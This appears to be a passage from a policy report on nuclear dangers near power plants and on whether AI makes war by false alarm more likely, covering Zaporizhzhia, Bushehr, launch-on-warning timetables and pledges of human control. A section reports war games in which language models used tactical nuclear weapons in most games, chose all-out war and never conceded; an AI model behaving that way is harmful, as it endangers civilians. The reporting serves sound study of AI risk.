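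Separation also has a military drawback, because an enemy that wanted to destroy the nuclear missiles would know which ones to attack. And if a warning satellite had only a nuclear role, its loss would be much more alarming, since there would be no conventional reason to attack it. Attacks on such satellites should become rarer, but an accidental one would be easier to mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

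Marking nuclear sites as off limits in a country's own targeting software would be much cheaper and wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. Every target file could record whether the target has a nuclear role, with a blank treated as "unknown" rather than "no". The software could block strikes on nuclear and unknown targets until a senior official approved them, and warn commanders when several planned strikes fell near nuclear sites. The delay would sometimes let a conventional missile escape, but that seems acceptable. However, the markings would be only as accurate as the intelligence behind them, and an enemy who learned which sites were off limits could hide conventional weapons there.

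Leaving warning sensors alone probably offers the most safety for the least military sacrifice. Acton judged that damaging the Armavir radar brought Ukraine only modest benefits, and that attacking the one at Orsk brought no direct benefits. Acton suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important warning satellites. Acton also suggests a norm among the three countries against cyber interference with command and warning systems, though this would be very hard to define and put into practice.

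This restraint may become harder to maintain. Acton expects longer-range conventional missiles to give more warning radars a role in conventional war, which would give enemies more reason to attack those radars. An agreement among the three largest nuclear powers wouldn't bind Ukraine or Iran, although the United States can put pressure on countries it arms.

The simplest remedy Acton proposes is to make military and political leaders more aware that an attack on a shared sensor may have a conventional purpose. When a radar stops working, warning displays could help by listing its conventional uses and showing which other sensors still cover the same area. The officer in the earlier example could then better judge whether losing the radar made an attack on the warheads five times as likely.

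## Military sites beside nuclear power plants and fuel facilities

A missile aimed at a barracks can cause a nuclear emergency if the barracks is next to a reactor, even if neither side has nuclear weapons. This danger is separate from entanglement because it comes from a release of radioactive material, or from a false belief that an attack has caused one. A government that thinks an enemy has contaminated its land on purpose might retaliate much more harshly than it would for an ordinary air raid.

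Mistakes could lead to this in three ways. Air defences near a plant could fire at something they had misidentified, and stray rounds or debris could damage the plant or look like an enemy attack on it. Targeting software could confuse a plant building with a military one beside it, much as an old target file led American forces to hit a school beside a base at Minab. People could also take a false report of radiation or damage as proof of an attack. There is no documented case of AI causing any of these mistakes at a nuclear site, but false reports have spread several times since 2022 without AI.

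### Soldiers and drones at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and it is close to the front line. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need electricity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps staff at the plant. In 2024 they reported armed troops, armoured personnel carriers and vehicles with mounted weapons, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment*. Russia said the troops were National Guard members and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear protection. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) describes gunfire inside and outside the perimeter in mid-2025. It also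 reports a military presence in the western parts of the turbine halls, which IAEA staff still could not enter.

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, gave the UN Security Council five principles for the plant in May 2023. As Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, set them out, they are roughly:

1. Nobody should attack the plant, or attack anyone from it.
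2. Nobody should use it as a base or store for heavy weapons, or for troops who could launch an attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
4. Everything essential to its safe operation should have protection from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

Grossi consulted both Russia and Ukraine, but the principles are not a treaty. They are also unclear about air defence. The second principle gives rocket launchers, artillery and tanks as examples of heavy weapons, but does not mention anti-drone guns, which would be useful for defending a plant under drone attack.

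Drones already come close to working reactors. One night in 2025, staff at the South Ukraine plant observed 22 drones in its monitoring zone, some within half a kilometre of the site. IAEA staff heard gunfire and explosions, and later visited a crater where one drone had come down, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Ukrinform's *IAEA warns of dangerous military activity near all of Ukraine's NPPs* describes repeated gunfire in response to drones in 2026.

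AI could help gunners tell drones from birds, but it would still raise many false alarms where birds far outnumber drones (the base-rate problem). Suppose a plant's radar picks up 2,000 birds and 20 hostile drones in a night, and a classifier identifies 99% of each correctly. It would flag about 20 birds along with the 20 drones, so if gunners fired at everything it flagged, about half their shots would be at birds.

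The worst recent misidentification by air defences in a country with nuclear plants occurred in January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. They did not blame AI. No nuclear plant was nearby, but the same error beside a reactor could have caused a missile or an aircraft to hit the plant.

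Even successfully intercepting a drone can endanger a nuclear plant. On 4 July 2025, falling debris from an intercepted drone triggered a protection system at a substation, and the Zaporizhzhia plant lost all outside power for almost four hours and had to rely on diesel generators. The IAEA at first heard only that the line had disconnected during air-raid alarms. Its staff learned about the debris when they visited the substation four weeks later. On the day of the outage, an official could easily have concluded that someone had cut the plant's power deliberately.

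Another drone hit Unit 6's turbine hall at Zaporizhzhia on 30 May 2026. Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine's nuclear sites* (2026) reports that IAEA experts found a hole in the wall and damage to the cladding of an empty pipe, but that the agency did not say who had sent the drone. Ukrinform's *Damage at Zaporizhzhia NPP recorded* adds that the experts found burnt remains of an optical cable. Some drones in this war trail a thin optical fibre that carries video back to a pilot, so the cable suggests that a person was steering this one.

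The attacks then became deadlier. On 18 August, a drone exploded at a bus stop used by plant staff, killing one person and injuring others, according to Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026). Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi'den Zaporijya Nükleer Santrali'ne İHA saldırısı sonrası itidal çağrısı* reports three more drone incidents at the site a week later. On 9 November, drones killed staff from the nuclear plant and the nearby thermal power station, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru. None of these accounts mentions AI.

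Losing electricity is probably more dangerous to the reactors at Zaporizhzhia than a single small drone. Rostampour (2026), in *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, counts 25 complete losses of outside power between the start of the war and mid-August 2026, 13 of them in the last four months of that period. The plant had ten outside lines before the war and was down to one. It has not lost reactor cooling or released radiation.

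### Bushehr and the other Iranian sites

Israel and then the United States deliberately attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The strikes did not result from a false alarm or a mistake about a neighbouring building, but they show how much the danger depends on the type of facility. At the Natanz enrichment plant, the attacks caused radiological and chemical contamination indoors, while radiation outside stayed normal. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, said the main concern inside was chemical toxicity. On 23 June, after the American strikes on Fordow, Esfahan and Natanz, Grossi reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had told the IAEA radiation outside the sites had not risen.

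A hit on Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, on the Persian Gulf, could be far worse. Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit could release a very large amount of radioactivity. So could a strike that disabled the only two power lines supplying the plant, because the reactor core might melt. In the worst case, people up to several hundred kilometres away might have to evacuate or take shelter.

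During the 2026 war, munitions repeatedly landed near the Bushehr plant. On 17 March one destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 4 April, in the fourth such incident in a few weeks, a fragment killed a security staff member and a building on the site was damaged. The Whistler's *IAEA Urges Restraint After Repeated Strikes Near Iran Nuclear Plant* quotes the IAEA's warning that even auxiliary buildings may contain vital safety equipment. On 6 April the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the perimeter, Reuters (2026) reported.

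Nobody has published what the attackers were aiming at. Bushehr also has naval facilities. According to Ammon News, the IAEA objected to the strikes "regardless of the nature of the intended targets". American forces used AI to suggest targets in this war, but no public evidence shows that it suggested any of those near the plant.

When weapons are accurate, mistakes about which building to hit matter more than poor aim. If a missile's errors follow a bell curve and half of all shots land within 50 metres of the aim point, about one shot in five will miss by more than 75 metres. If half land within 10 metres, a miss that large should practically never happen unless the guidance fails or somebody jams it. But if the target file has the wrong coordinates, the same missile will hit the wrong building just as accurately.

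Targeting software should never propose a target within a set distance of a reactor, and the exclusion zone should also cover the plant's power and cooling supply. A circle of 500 metres would have included the structure destroyed on 17 March, but it would miss a substation several kilometres away that feeds the plant. Software could rank that substation highly if it also powers a naval base. In May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed diesel power, as IAEA (2026) told its board. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates* reports that the United States blamed Iran for the attack, directly or through proxies.

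### False reports of a strike

On 19 June 2025 an Israeli military spokesperson said Israel had struck Bushehr. An official later called the statement a mistake, but would neither confirm nor deny that anything had hit the site, according to Iran International's *Israel denies Bushehr strike after Russia warns of nuclear catastrophe* (2025). Russia built the Bushehr plant and had workers there, and the head of its nuclear company, Rosatom, warned the same day that a strike on the reactor would be comparable to Chernobyl. Other governments are especially likely to believe a false claim by the supposed attacker, because they will assume it knows what it bombed.

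The name "Bushehr" adds to the confusion because it refers to a city, a province and a power plant. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a provincial official's statement on 9 July 2026 that American attacks had hit several targets in the province, including the plant's perimeter. The next day Grossi said the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any attack on the plant itself, only in its vicinity, Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reported. A week later Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026) rejected an Al Jazeera report that American strikes had damaged the plant. A language model summarising such reports could easily shorten "targets in Bushehr province" to "Bushehr", which a reader might take to mean the reactor, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

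The IAEA can help correct such reports, but its access varies. It stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 and resumed them around the start of June, but only at Bushehr. In between, it relied on satellite images, Iran's own reports and a regional radiation-monitoring network, which IAEA (2026) described in March as on alert.

### The radiation readings at Chernobyl in 2022

Russian troops entered the exclusion zone around Chernobyl on 24 February 2022. That evening and the next day, automatic sensors in the zone reported sharp rises in gamma radiation. The largest spike was from about 3 to about 65 microsieverts an hour. At that level, a person would need roughly four days to receive the dose from a typical chest CT scan, but a twentyfold rise during an invasion looked like evidence of a damaged reactor or waste store.

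Within about a day, the IAEA judged the radiation levels low and within the range measured since the zone was created, based on figures of up to 9.46 microsieverts an hour from Ukraine's nuclear regulator. The regulator suggested that heavy military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil, and many news outlets repeated this explanation.

In 2023 Mike Wood and colleagues argued in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity* that neither disturbed soil nor a leak was a plausible cause of the readings. Most of the gamma radiation reaching these sensors already comes from the surrounding ground, so throwing some of the soil into the air should add little. They suggested that the invasion had disrupted the wireless signals that carried the readings.

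The same year, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta proposed a third explanation, that somebody had fabricated the data. He found patterns among the readings from different sensors that he thought real radiation would not produce. If he is right, somebody either spoofed the data or tampered with them after they arrived. But he did not establish who did it, and it is hard to distinguish deliberately false data from a communications fault from outside the system. Wood's argument against the soil explanation seems strong, but it remains unclear whether the cause was interference or fabrication, neither of which involves AI.

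In February 2025 a drone attack on the same site pierced the shelter over the destroyed reactor and started fires, as IAEA's *Update 276* (2025) describes, but radiation levels outside stayed normal. In 2022 the sensors had shown high radiation when there was apparently no leak. A radiation alarm alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a normal reading does not rule one out.

Software could test a suspicious radiation spike against the weather and neighbouring sensors, since a real cloud of radioactive material should drift with the wind. Air samples would be better evidence because they can show which radioactive substances are present. Fresh iodine-131, for example, would point to a reactor that had run recently, and no reactor at Chernobyl has run since 2000. The software check needs working instruments, but in July 2026 more than two-thirds of the radiation monitors around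 Zaporizhzhia appeared to be sending no data, according to Rostampour. A drone also damaged the weather instruments at the plant's radiation laboratory, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Says Drone Damaged Equipment at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant in Ukraine*.

### The Kirana Hills rumours of 2025

Pakistan tested components of its nuclear weapons in the 1980s in the Kirana Hills, near the Mushaf air base at Sargodha. When India struck that base on 10 May 2025, people on social media claimed that a missile had also hit a nuclear store in the hills and caused a leak. They shared a forged safety notice and flight-tracking data that seemed to show an American radiation-survey aircraft over Pakistan, but the aircraft had reportedly belonged to Pakistan for years.

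The Indian air force issued its denial two days after the strike, and the IAEA said about three days later that it knew of no leak. The IAEA's statement is good evidence against a large release, but the agency does not inspect Pakistan's weapons stores. Ordinary gamma sensors at a distance could also miss a small plutonium leak, because plutonium gives off mainly alpha particles, which travel only a few centimetres in air.

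In July the satellite-imagery analyst Damien Symon published a picture that he said showed an impact mark on the hills. If he is right, the story of a strike was partly true, though there is no evidence of the leak. No public evidence shows that AI produced the forged notice or started the rumours.

| Report | What the first check established | Time taken | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on Bushehr, June 2025 | Israel withdrew its statement | Hours | Why the spokesperson made it |
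| Structure destroyed near the Bushehr reactor, March 2026 | The IAEA confirmed the damage | Less than a day | What the attackers were aiming at |
| Radiation spikes at Chernobyl, February 2022 | The reported levels were not dangerous | About a day | Whether interference or fabrication caused them |
| Leak in the Kirana Hills, May 2025 | The IAEA knew of no leak | About five days | Whether a missile hit the hills |

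Even the fastest of these checks took longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. This delay matters less than it would in missile warning, because a government that suspects a leak can order people to shelter while it waits for better evidence before retaliating.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rule is Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, even ones that are military targets, if an attack may release radioactive material and so cause severe losses among civilians. The same test applies to other military targets at or near the station. An attacker may therefore have to spare a missile battery beside a reactor, even if it could lawfully destroy the same battery elsewhere.

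A power station loses this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A similar exception covers military targets nearby. Under the article, states must try to avoid placing such targets near a plant, but they may place weapons there whose only purpose is to defend it. Anti-drone guns at Zaporizhzhia could therefore be lawful, but artillery firing from there at Ukrainian positions would not count as defending the plant.

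The article has other, equally important gaps. It covers nuclear power stations but not enrichment plants or research reactors, and it doesn't define "the vicinity", so a distant substation may fall outside it. Russia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not. Those five must still follow the general rules of war, which require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. These rules don't set a minimum time for an officer to check a target that software has proposed.

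The IAEA's member states have gone further, declaring in resolutions that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of international law (quoted in IAEA, 2026). The resolutions cover fuel facilities as well as power stations, but they are not a treaty and did not prevent the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

India and Pakistan have a separate agreement, signed in 1988 and in force since 1991. Each promises not to take any action "aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations, defined to include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. They exchange lists of these sites and their coordinates every January, and did so in 2026 after the previous year's fighting.

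Because the agreement uses the words "aimed at", it does not protect targets next to nuclear sites. If India attacked a runway and a stray missile hit a nuclear store, India could argue that it had kept the agreement. The agreement also does not clearly cover an air base such as Nur Khan, which is near a nuclear headquarters but is not itself known to store nuclear material. The lists are secret, and neither country can inspect the other's sites to check that its list is complete.

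Each country could still use the other's list of coordinates to mark sites as off limits in its own targeting software, although this would protect only the sites that the other side had chosen to declare.

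## Whether AI makes war by false alarm more or less likely

Unlike a government that suspects a radiation leak, one that suspects a missile attack may have only minutes to decide, and pessimists fear that AI will make a fatal mistake in those minutes more likely. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI will shape the warnings that leaders receive.
2. Some serious false alarms will still occur.
3. Leaders will believe one of them.
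4. Some states may launch nuclear weapons before the supposed attack lands.
5. No later check will stop the launch.

The risk of war by false alarm depends on how often leaders believe and act on false alarms, as well as how often the alarms occur. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year. Its leaders believe one in 100, order a launch in a tenth of the cases where they believe the alarm, and half of those orders are carried out. On average, there would be one mistaken launch every 2,000 years. If AI cut false alarms tenfold and changed nothing else, there would be one every 20,000 years. That gain would disappear if AI also made leaders ten times as likely to believe a false alarm.

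These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how pessimists could be right even if AI reduces the number of false alarms. War by false alarm could still become more likely if leaders trust the remaining alarms much more or have less time to question them.

### Whether leaders will get false warnings and believe them

AI will almost certainly shape some warnings, even if no government puts it in a nuclear command post. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. All of these can affect how a leader interprets an alarm. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to be more likely to automate early warning if it fears losing its nuclear command system in an attack. Such a state would also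 have more reason than most to launch early.

Some serious false alarms will almost certainly persist. Better classifiers can reject more fires and reflections, but they can't stop a test message from reaching a live display or tell an exercise from preparations for war. Still, one serious false alarm in ten years would be far better than the four the United States had in 18 months in 1979–80.

The premise that leaders will believe a false alarm is much less certain. People have dismissed every known nuclear false alarm, but experiments on automation bias show that they sometimes accept a machine's answer over good contrary evidence. Richter and Tom suggest that operators short of time may rely on a single high-confidence result from fusion software instead of checking whether two separate kinds of sensor agree. Leaders are also more likely to believe an alarm in a severe crisis, and have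 more reason to, because an attack really is more likely then. The premise is therefore fairly strong in a severe crisis but weak in normal times.

### The launch-on-warning timetable

Launch on warning exists because an enemy knows where a state's missile silos are, and the state may want to fire its missiles before the enemy can destroy them. In the American timetable that Falcone and colleagues describe, silo-based missiles must be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch itself, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, contacting the president and the president's decision. The president doesn't have to launch and can choose to wait.

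The time left for the decision itself is shorter still. Barrett and colleagues use estimates from the 1980s, whose best guesses, in minutes, are roughly these:

| Country under supposed attack | Intercontinental missiles, after satellites and radar agree | Intercontinental missiles, after one kind of sensor | Submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 20 | 0 to 3 |
| Russia | 11 | 16 | 0 |

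Waiting for a second kind of sensor adds about five minutes. Barrett and colleagues call launching after this wait "launch under attack" and launching on data from only one kind of sensor "launch on warning". They assume that both countries wait in calm periods but act on one kind of sensor in a crisis. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time for a decision.

Less is known about Russia. Since its doctrine changed in 2020, it may no longer follow the Soviet plan, described by Podvig, to wait for explosions before retaliating. A 2004 book edited by Podvig, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, reports that Russia could issue a missile-attack signal on radar data alone. In that case, it might apply stricter criteria for identifying targets and track them for longer.

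China seems to be moving towards launch on warning. It calls this "early warning counterstrike", which means firing back after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. Richter and Tom cite a December 2025 Pentagon assessment that China has large radars and infrared satellites for this purpose. They also cite a 2020 Chinese military textbook that treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as necessary for the future nuclear force.

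Richter and Tom conclude that China probably does not require satellites and radar to agree before it retaliates. Their evidence is that Chinese researchers emphasise speed and sensor fusion, and that Chinese publications discuss technical fixes for false alarms much more than political safeguards. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a rule about when to fire nuclear weapons would probably be secret. They list what would change their minds, such as evidence that China's software assesses data from each kind of sensor separately. They think it unlikely that China has automated its retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a prominent Chinese expert and retired senior colonel, argued publicly that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

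### Why waiting makes false alarms less dangerous

A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can tolerate far more false alarms than one that launches on warning. Suppose a government will accept no more than one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. If it launches on warning, and one serious false alarm in 100 would lead to a launch, it can tolerate only one such alarm a century. In 1979–80, the American warning system produced them at more than 250 times that rate.

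Now suppose the government launches only after nuclear explosions on its territory. A false alarm can't produce those, so a mistaken launch would require a second, much stranger error, such as mistaking an industrial accident for a nuclear explosion. If that second error followed one alarm in 100,000, the government could tolerate ten serious false alarms a year, a thousand times as many.

A state that waits before responding to a warning needs weapons that will survive an attack, someone left with the authority to order their use, and communications that still work. The United States probably meets the first condition easily because it has submarines at sea, but a country with a small arsenal may not.

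Even if AI is never used in a warning system, it could increase the pressure to launch early by helping an enemy find the weapons that are meant to survive a first strike. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that fear of falling behind in AI may push a state to adopt launch on warning. This seems to be one of the pessimists' best arguments, because filtering out false alarms more effectively would not reduce that pressure.

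### Whether a later check would stop a launch

The people who could stop a false alarm from leading to a launch are a much weaker safeguard if they all read the same AI summary. Launch crews, who act last, check that the order is genuine but do not check whether the attack is real.

A state could also remove the human checks on purpose. The Soviet Union came fairly close with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. Only if it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership did it pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still took the final step. In principle, Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to hurry.

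A system that launched automatically on a warning would be much more dangerous. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a government could gain from threatening to use one. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, but had not explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. About half then read that Putin threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. The others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

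The automated threat was more believable. Compared with people who read that Putin would decide, those who read the automated threat put the chance of a nuclear strike if NATO defied the warning about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of a launch by mistake 13 points higher. About 20% of them strongly opposed defying the warning, compared with 11% of the other group. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording and gave mostly similar results, but the difference in willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

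In the third survey, 117 members of the British parliament thought a nuclear strike about equally likely (39%) whether the explicit threat was automated or not, but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. They also saw little difference in the risk of an accident (28% for the automated threat and 26% for the non-automated one). They seem to have underestimated the risk that automation adds, given that a Patriot launcher in automatic mode fired at a false track in 2003 and killed a pilot.

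The surveys suggest a motive for automating a launch, but they don't show that any government intends to do it, because they measured how people in one threatened country reacted to an imaginary threat. If a state did build the system in the scenario, one false detection would be enough to start a nuclear war, because no person would have to believe the detection before the launch.

### The case for optimism

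Optimists expect AI to reject more false tracks, detect real launches earlier and give leaders more time. The evidence is strongest for rejecting false tracks, since Northrop Grumman's filter removed 80% of them in its trial. It is harder to demonstrate the value of extra time than to calculate it.

Barrett and colleagues assume that operators need 3.5 minutes on average to work out that an ambiguous reading is false, and that longer delays are increasingly rare. On that assumption, if leaders have three minutes, 42% of false readings would still be unresolved when time runs out. Detecting the supposed launch two minutes earlier would cut this to 24%. Software that halved the average checking time would cut it to 18%, and both improvements together to 6%. With 11 minutes available, faster checking alone would reduce the unresolved share from 4% to 0.2%.

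Real improvements would probably be smaller, because the readings that take people longest to interpret may also confuse the software, and planners may use the minutes saved to respond faster.

Better detection could also dispel false fears that begin outside the warning system, because a screen showing no attack is more reassuring when the system rarely misses one. Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack is already under way, perhaps because of a rumour or a cyber intrusion, and the screens show nothing. That chance falls to about 1 in 1,000 if the system detects 90% of attacks, and to about 1 in 100,000 if it detects 99.9%.

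The optimists have the better argument about everyday clutter, but their case is weaker for a crisis, when AI would face unfamiliar conditions and leaders would be more inclined to believe it.

### An estimate of the risk without AI

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch in response to a false alarm. Their 2013 model doesn't include AI, but it shows which parts of the problem matter most. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a disaster. In this case, a false alarm has to occur, officials have to escalate it to the highest level of conference, and a leader has to order a launch. They drew 10,000 sets of plausible values for the uncertain inputs and calculated the annual risk for each.

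| Assumption | Median annual chance | Mean annual chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, so quoting "2% a year" as a finding would be a mistake. A steady annual risk of 2% would have meant about an even chance of such a war between 1975 and 2012.

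Several of the model's assumptions are open to question. It treats Russian warning procedures as equivalent to American ones and assumes that the alarm rates of 1977–83 still applied in 2013. Its most likely value for the frequency of severe crises, one every 50 years, is based on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The weakest assumption is about what a leader would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching after a false alarm, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. Their formula uses that single case to estimate an average one-in-three chance of launching in a calm period. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. Both figures reflect a lack of data, and they probably overstate leaders' willingness to launch.

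The model is more useful for comparing dangers. On its assumptions, severe crises take up only about half a day a year on average but account for roughly half the total risk. An AI system that performed badly in a crisis could therefore increase the overall risk, even if it performed very well the rest of the year. The uncertain inputs that affect the result most include how long leaders have to decide, how often serious alarms occur and how willing leaders are to launch, and better detection software can directly improve only some of these.

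Governments may not have better estimates. A 2016 paper from RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

### War games between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied what AI would do if it made the decisions itself. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

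At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Two of those three wars happened because of a rule that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, once a final nuclear warning and once a campaign of limited strikes, and the rule raised it to the maximum. In the third war, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

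Critics reasonably object that the accidents could only make things worse, so the rule pushed every game toward escalation. Payne reports that accidents caused two of the three wars, but the headline figures count accidental moves along with deliberate ones. A three-step accident could turn nuclear posturing into the use of a tactical weapon, so some of the 95% may be accidental. But the rule can't explain why the models refused to concede anything.

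In the result most relevant to launch on warning, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a launch-on-warning decision has an extremely tight deadline, and a model that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline might not stay cautious under one.

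The games provide evidence about how these models respond to a conflict, but almost none about detection. The players never had to judge a sensor reading or respond to a false report of an attack, because they learned each turn what the opponent had actually done. Accidents in the games were real moves that the opponent hadn't intended, like the missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in 2022.

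They also had no human players. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Researchers are now building broader tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, proliferation and arms control. To test how models handle false alarms, researchers would have to give them readings from real false alarms mixed with readings from simulated attacks, and count how often each model told the two apart.

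### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. Schwartz and Horowitz list policy commitments by China, France, Britain and the United States to limit AI in nuclear command, but none by Russia.

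These promises weaken the premise that no later check will stop a launch, because they rule out a machine that fires by itself. They do little to weaken the premise that leaders will believe a false alarm. A president could keep every promise and still order a launch because of a wrong AI assessment. Su and colleagues add that states have not agreed on what "human control" means or which steps before the final decision it covers. A pledge to show leaders at least one sensor reading that AI has not processed would be narrower and much more useful, though other countries would struggle to verify it.

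### The US–China alert channel

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Within a week the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

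A quick message could stop leaders from believing a false alarm. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, for example, a prompt message might keep China from treating the intrusion as preparation for war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel for such messages or what would happen after an alert.

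The channel may also be little help when a warning system malfunctions. A government would be reluctant to tell a rival that its missile warning had just failed, and a message that took an hour to approve would arrive after any missiles had landed. The work on military crisis communications is probably more important here, because officers could use a direct line to ask about a missile while it was still in the air.

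### Independent fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of nuclear weapons and related systems for ways the weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Older reviews could assume that a system behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe for AI that changes with each update.

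Such reviews would mainly weaken the premise that serious false alarms will persist. Reviewers could find a test connection to a live display, or a summary that hides a disagreement between sensors, before either caused a false alarm. They could also find out where AI already shapes warnings, which officials may not fully know. But a review helps only if somebody acts on it. NORAD's request for a separate test computer was not funded until after the false alarm of November 1979.

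### Changes of posture

A false alarm can start a war because a state may launch before impact, and changing when it is prepared to fire would make that less likely. This is the most powerful remedy because it works against every kind of false alarm, including kinds nobody has foreseen. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues for taking American and Russian weapons off high alert, and NTI has also called for ending their readiness for prompt launch.

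The usual objection to lowering alert levels is that two countries that had done so might race to raise them again in a crisis, each fearing that the other would finish first. It is also hard to verify that a missile is off alert. To get around both problems, Podvig has proposed that each country take its forces off alert part of the time and keep the schedule secret, so that an attacker could never know when it was safe to strike. In Barrett and colleagues' model, doing this half the time in both countries cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.5% a year. But if one side learned to detect the other's schedule, it could attack while the other's forces were off alert.

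Moving submarines might help more. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles took as long to arrive as intercontinental ones, the model's median risk would fall to 0.3%. It would fall to 0.5% even if only one country did so. The other side would have to believe that the submarines had moved, and a country that broke the arrangement could gain the advantage of surprise.

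"Decide under attack" is a delayed strike order that Falcone and colleagues want presidents to be able to cancel. James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed it. The missiles would stay ready and the strike would go ahead even if the president died, which reduces the pressure to decide in minutes. The main weakness, as Falcone and colleagues acknowledge, is that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly and then cut communications, so that the cancellation never arrived. A safer version would require a fresh order after the first explosion, although an attack that killed the leaders might then prevent retaliation.

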